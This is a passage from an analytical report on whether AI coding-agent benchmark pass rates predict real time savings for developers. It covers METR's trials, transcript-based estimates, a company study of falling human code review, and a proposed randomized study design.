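For a two-hour task, the pass rate predicts 74 minutes of work with AI, while a 19% slowdown means about 143 minutes. Screen recordings show that developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting for it, or about 19 of the 143 minutes. That is less than a third of the 69-minute difference, so the AI probably also saved much less work than its pass rate implied. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code.

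This comparison is rough. The developers worked back and forth with the AI instead of receiving a finished draft, and they could ignore the AI at any time. The August study also covered only 18 issues.

The same models helped some developers more than others. There was moderate evidence that AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of task they already knew well. By contrast, a developer using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves or shares code) for the first time thought the job would have taken three hours longer without AI. An agent's pass rate is the same whoever uses it, so it can't predict these differences.

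### A follow-up with missing tasks

In August 2025, METR started a larger experiment with newer tools, and it reported the results in February (METR, 2026). Ten developers from the original trial and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects.

| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
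| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing by hand, and one completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

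Holding back tasks from an experiment can hide much of AI's benefit. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI reduces four of them to half an hour without affecting the rest. AI cuts her total by 30%, from 20 hours to 14. If she holds back three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the experiment measures a cut of only 11%, from 14 hours to 12.5.

METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an independent reanalysis, puts the overall speed-up at about 6% in METR's data and 20% under assumptions deliberately chosen to favour AI.

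The time measurements also had problems. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Others said the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote, so the times were not always comparable.

The returning developers are the best evidence here that uplift has risen along with agents' scores. Pass rates rose by roughly 28 percentage points a year in METR's study of SWE-bench patches, and over a shorter period the trial's result went from a slowdown to an apparent speed-up. But the confidence intervals for the two trial results overlap, and only ten of the original 16 developers returned. Two results are also too few to estimate how much time each extra benchmark point saves.

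### Transcripts that give rejected work no credit

METR has also tried to estimate uplift without asking anyone to give up AI. A METR researcher collected 5,305 transcripts from January 2026 in which seven of METR's technical staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. GPT-5 read a compressed version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful output without AI. The researcher divided this estimate by the time the staff member had spent, counting every ten-minute window in which they typed at least one message.

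The results ranged from about 1.5x to 13x, which METR calls a soft upper bound on uplift. GPT-5's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of the 34 human estimates they were checked against, and most of its errors were overestimates. The person with the highest result averaged more than two main agents running at once, while the others averaged between about 1 and 1.5.

Under its instructions, GPT-5 must count any work the user rejects as zero minutes, which brings back the assumption that failed drafts are worthless. Whether a failed draft gets any credit then depends on what the user does next.

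The nearly finished ablation is missing one of its six training runs. The researcher notices this after spending 30 minutes with the agent on a job that takes six hours by hand. The table is based on the assumption that GPT-5 estimates the length of the job correctly.

| What she does next | Credited time | Measured saving | Actual saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the agent to fix it, which takes her 10 minutes, and approves the result | 360 min | 9x | 9x |
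| Says it is wrong, closes the session and finishes by hand in 20 minutes | 0 min | 0x | 7.2x |
| Closes the session without comment and finishes by hand in 20 minutes | 360 min | 12x | 7.2x |
| Closes the session without comment and spends 30 minutes getting the whole job done in a new one | 720 min | 12x | 6x |

In the first case, GPT-5 still counts the value of the failed draft if the session later succeeds, because it credits the final result however many corrections it took. In the second, the draft saved her more than five hours but gets no credit. The last two cases overstate the saving, because GPT-5 tends to count work as successful if the user leaves without complaining, and it scores each transcript separately, so it can count the same job twice.

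The method also excludes work that the user abandons. If an agent's quick test convinces a researcher to drop an idea and ask for something else, the test may not count, even though it could have saved her a week.

The method also misses part of the review time. If someone types a message and then reads code for half an hour without typing, the method records only ten minutes. This makes the time saving look larger, particularly for people who review carefully.

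Epoch AI applied a similar method to 41 core contributors to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. Three AI models estimated how long each merged pull request would have taken without AI. By these estimates, contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on 8% of the days they contributed in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

These figures exclude drafts that nobody merged. If a contributor repaired a failed draft and then merged it, the estimate covers the whole result, including the part she wrote herself. Epoch AI treats its figures only as an upper bound on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built differently.

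### Saving time on less valuable work

An engineer who works ten times faster on certain tasks doesn't necessarily produce ten times as much value, because some of those tasks may be ones they would have skipped without AI. METR's staff used Claude Code for some jobs of this kind. For one person, these jobs made up about 47% of the time that a sample of eight pull requests was estimated to take without AI.

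METR (2026), in *Task Substitution and Uplift*, distinguishes uplift on old tasks (those a person would do without AI), uplift on new tasks (those she chooses once she has AI) and uplift in value. If people choose their tasks sensibly, then under some simplifying assumptions

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

METR gives the example of an engineer who divides an eight-hour day equally between documents and pull requests, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time a pull request takes. Her old day's work of four documents and four pull requests now takes six hours, so uplift on old tasks is 8/6, or 1.33x. If she keeps dividing her time equally, she produces four documents and eight pull requests. That would have taken 12 hours without AI, so uplift on new tasks is 12/8, or 1.5x. The increase in value lies somewhere between these two figures.

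The range widens as AI gets faster at some tasks but not others. If pull requests took five hours without AI and one hour with it, uplift would be 1.67x on old tasks and 3x on new ones. METR puts the uplift in value at 2.24x, assuming value is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests.

Task selection explains some of the gap between the speed-ups in METR's trials and its transcripts. Developers in the trials listed their tasks before they knew whether they could use AI, although some probably already had AI in mind. The transcripts contain only tasks for which people chose to use AI, so they should show a much larger speed-up even without measurement error.

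METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking about speed and value separately. The median respondent claimed to work 3x as fast with AI. The median estimate for value was between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the wording of the question. In answers to a single wording of the value question, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027.

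These answers fit the idea that better agents bring more uplift, but they are weak evidence for it. Respondents knew that the models had improved, which may have influenced how they remembered the previous year. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. METR's staff, who knew how badly developers in the 2025 trial had misjudged their speed, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents gave at least two answers of 10x or more. METR could look at public work from two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

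Research value is even further from a coding score, because code is only one part of research. METR (2026) examined in July how much more value a researcher creates if she produces eight times as much code. One of its models is a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas function:

value = codeᵃ × otherᵇ, with a + b = 1

Here, "other" includes thinking, writing and running experiments, and a is the weight of code. If a is one third and everything else stays the same, eight times as much code doubles the value. If a is one quarter, the same increase multiplies the value by about 1.7. A benchmark score for writing code gives no information about a.

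### More output and less human review at one company

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to merge twice as many pull requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

| | Earlier level | Later level |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
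| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer rose 2.09x, but some of that increase may have had causes other than AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of coworkers whose use didn't change in the same months. Their main estimate was a gain of 1.46x at the level of AI use in April 2026. The developers chose when to start using AI, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Across statistical methods, the average effect of adopting AI ranged from about 14% to 42%, and the lower estimates were not significant at the 5% level.

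The gain was about 12% when a developer started using AI and reached roughly 2x after nine months. If this growth came from practice, a benchmark score for the agent would not reflect it. But the models also improved during those months, and He and colleagues could not separate the two effects.

Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects the company had started since 2022. In older projects, the estimate was 12% and not statistically significant. The newer projects also used more modern programming languages and tools, so age may not fully explain the difference. Still, the result fits the slowdown METR found in large, mature projects.

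The number of pull requests rose 3.1x but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5x, so each reviewer had about twice as many. If the shares in the table and the 3.1x increase have roughly the same starting point, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The author of a pull request may have saved time while a colleague spent more, or while nobody checked the work.

The evidence on how much more review AI-written code needs is inconsistent. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. He et al. found no difference in the number of rounds, but AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. That includes time when nobody was working on them, so it doesn't show how much longer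 reviewers spent reading.

Review can also seem to take little effort because people skip it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agents' pull requests in popular projects, although maintainers may have read some without leaving a comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source AI research projects, people other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower when there were signs of AI, but the gap disappeared when the paper weighted the figures by contributor.

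Less review did not lead to an obvious drop in quality at the company in He and colleagues' study. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly across the company, and it didn't rise when developers started using AI. But He and colleagues caution that such measures miss many defects and don't show how easy the code will be to maintain.

### A study that could test the prediction

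None of these studies reports a pass rate or partial-credit score alongside measured time savings on the same tasks. GDPval reports speed-ups, but OpenAI calculated them from win rates. Dibia and colleagues came closer when they compared test results and edit similarity with programmers' ratings of failed code, but they didn't time any repairs. The LessWrong post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* complains more broadly that there is no good data on how well people perform together with AI.

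A direct test would randomly decide, for each task, whether a person starts from an agent's draft or from scratch. Before that, the organisers would collect real tasks, have an agent attempt every one, and record whether each draft passed and how much partial credit it earned.

The order matters because agents tend to fail on harder tasks. If the organisers made drafts only for the people who would use them, they couldn't tell whether the failed draft or the harder task had slowed someone down. With a scored draft for every task, they can compare people who received a failed draft with people who started without a draft on tasks where the draft also failed.

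Participants shouldn't see the scores, since someone who knows a draft passed will check it less carefully. They would review the draft, write down what they think is wrong, and repair it or throw it away. Screen recordings would give separate times for review and repair. An expert who doesn't know what each person started with would check the finished work, so that nobody appears to save time by missing errors.

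The organisers could then fit a model such as

log(time) = difficulty + D × (a + b × pass + c × credit)

where D is 1 for people who start from the draft and 0 for everyone else, pass is 1 or 0, and credit is the partial-credit score. The difficulty term has to allow for the fact that tasks with failed drafts are often harder. If c is close to zero, partial credit adds nothing to the pass/fail result. If b is close to zero, partial credit is enough by itself.

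If the study finds a = 0.1, b = −0.2 and c = −0.4, a failed draft with no credit would lengthen the job by 11%, while a failed draft with a credit of 0.8 would shorten it by 20%. A passing draft with full credit would shorten it by 39%. The recorded review times would show how much of each effect came from checking the draft.

The study would need to be larger than METR's first trial. It would need about 115 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% cut in time, if times vary about as much as METR's confidence interval implies. Testing failed and passing drafts separately would take four groups, or 460 tasks, assuming half the drafts fail. At two hours per task and $150 an hour, paying participants would cost up to about $138,000. Testing whether partial credit distinguishes good failed drafts from bad ones would probably take even more tasks.

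Including drafts from several agents would show whether higher-scoring agents also save people more time. Another group could keep working with the agent after receiving the draft, since OpenAI's data suggest that many successes on longer tasks need human intervention.

Developers might still avoid the study or hold back tasks, as they did in METR's follow-up. METR suggests running shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, or giving everyone a fixed set of tasks. Fixed tasks would prevent people from holding any back, but participants would know them less well than their own work. This could make AI look more helpful than it is to experts working on their own projects. A short experiment would miss any gains that take months of practice to appear.
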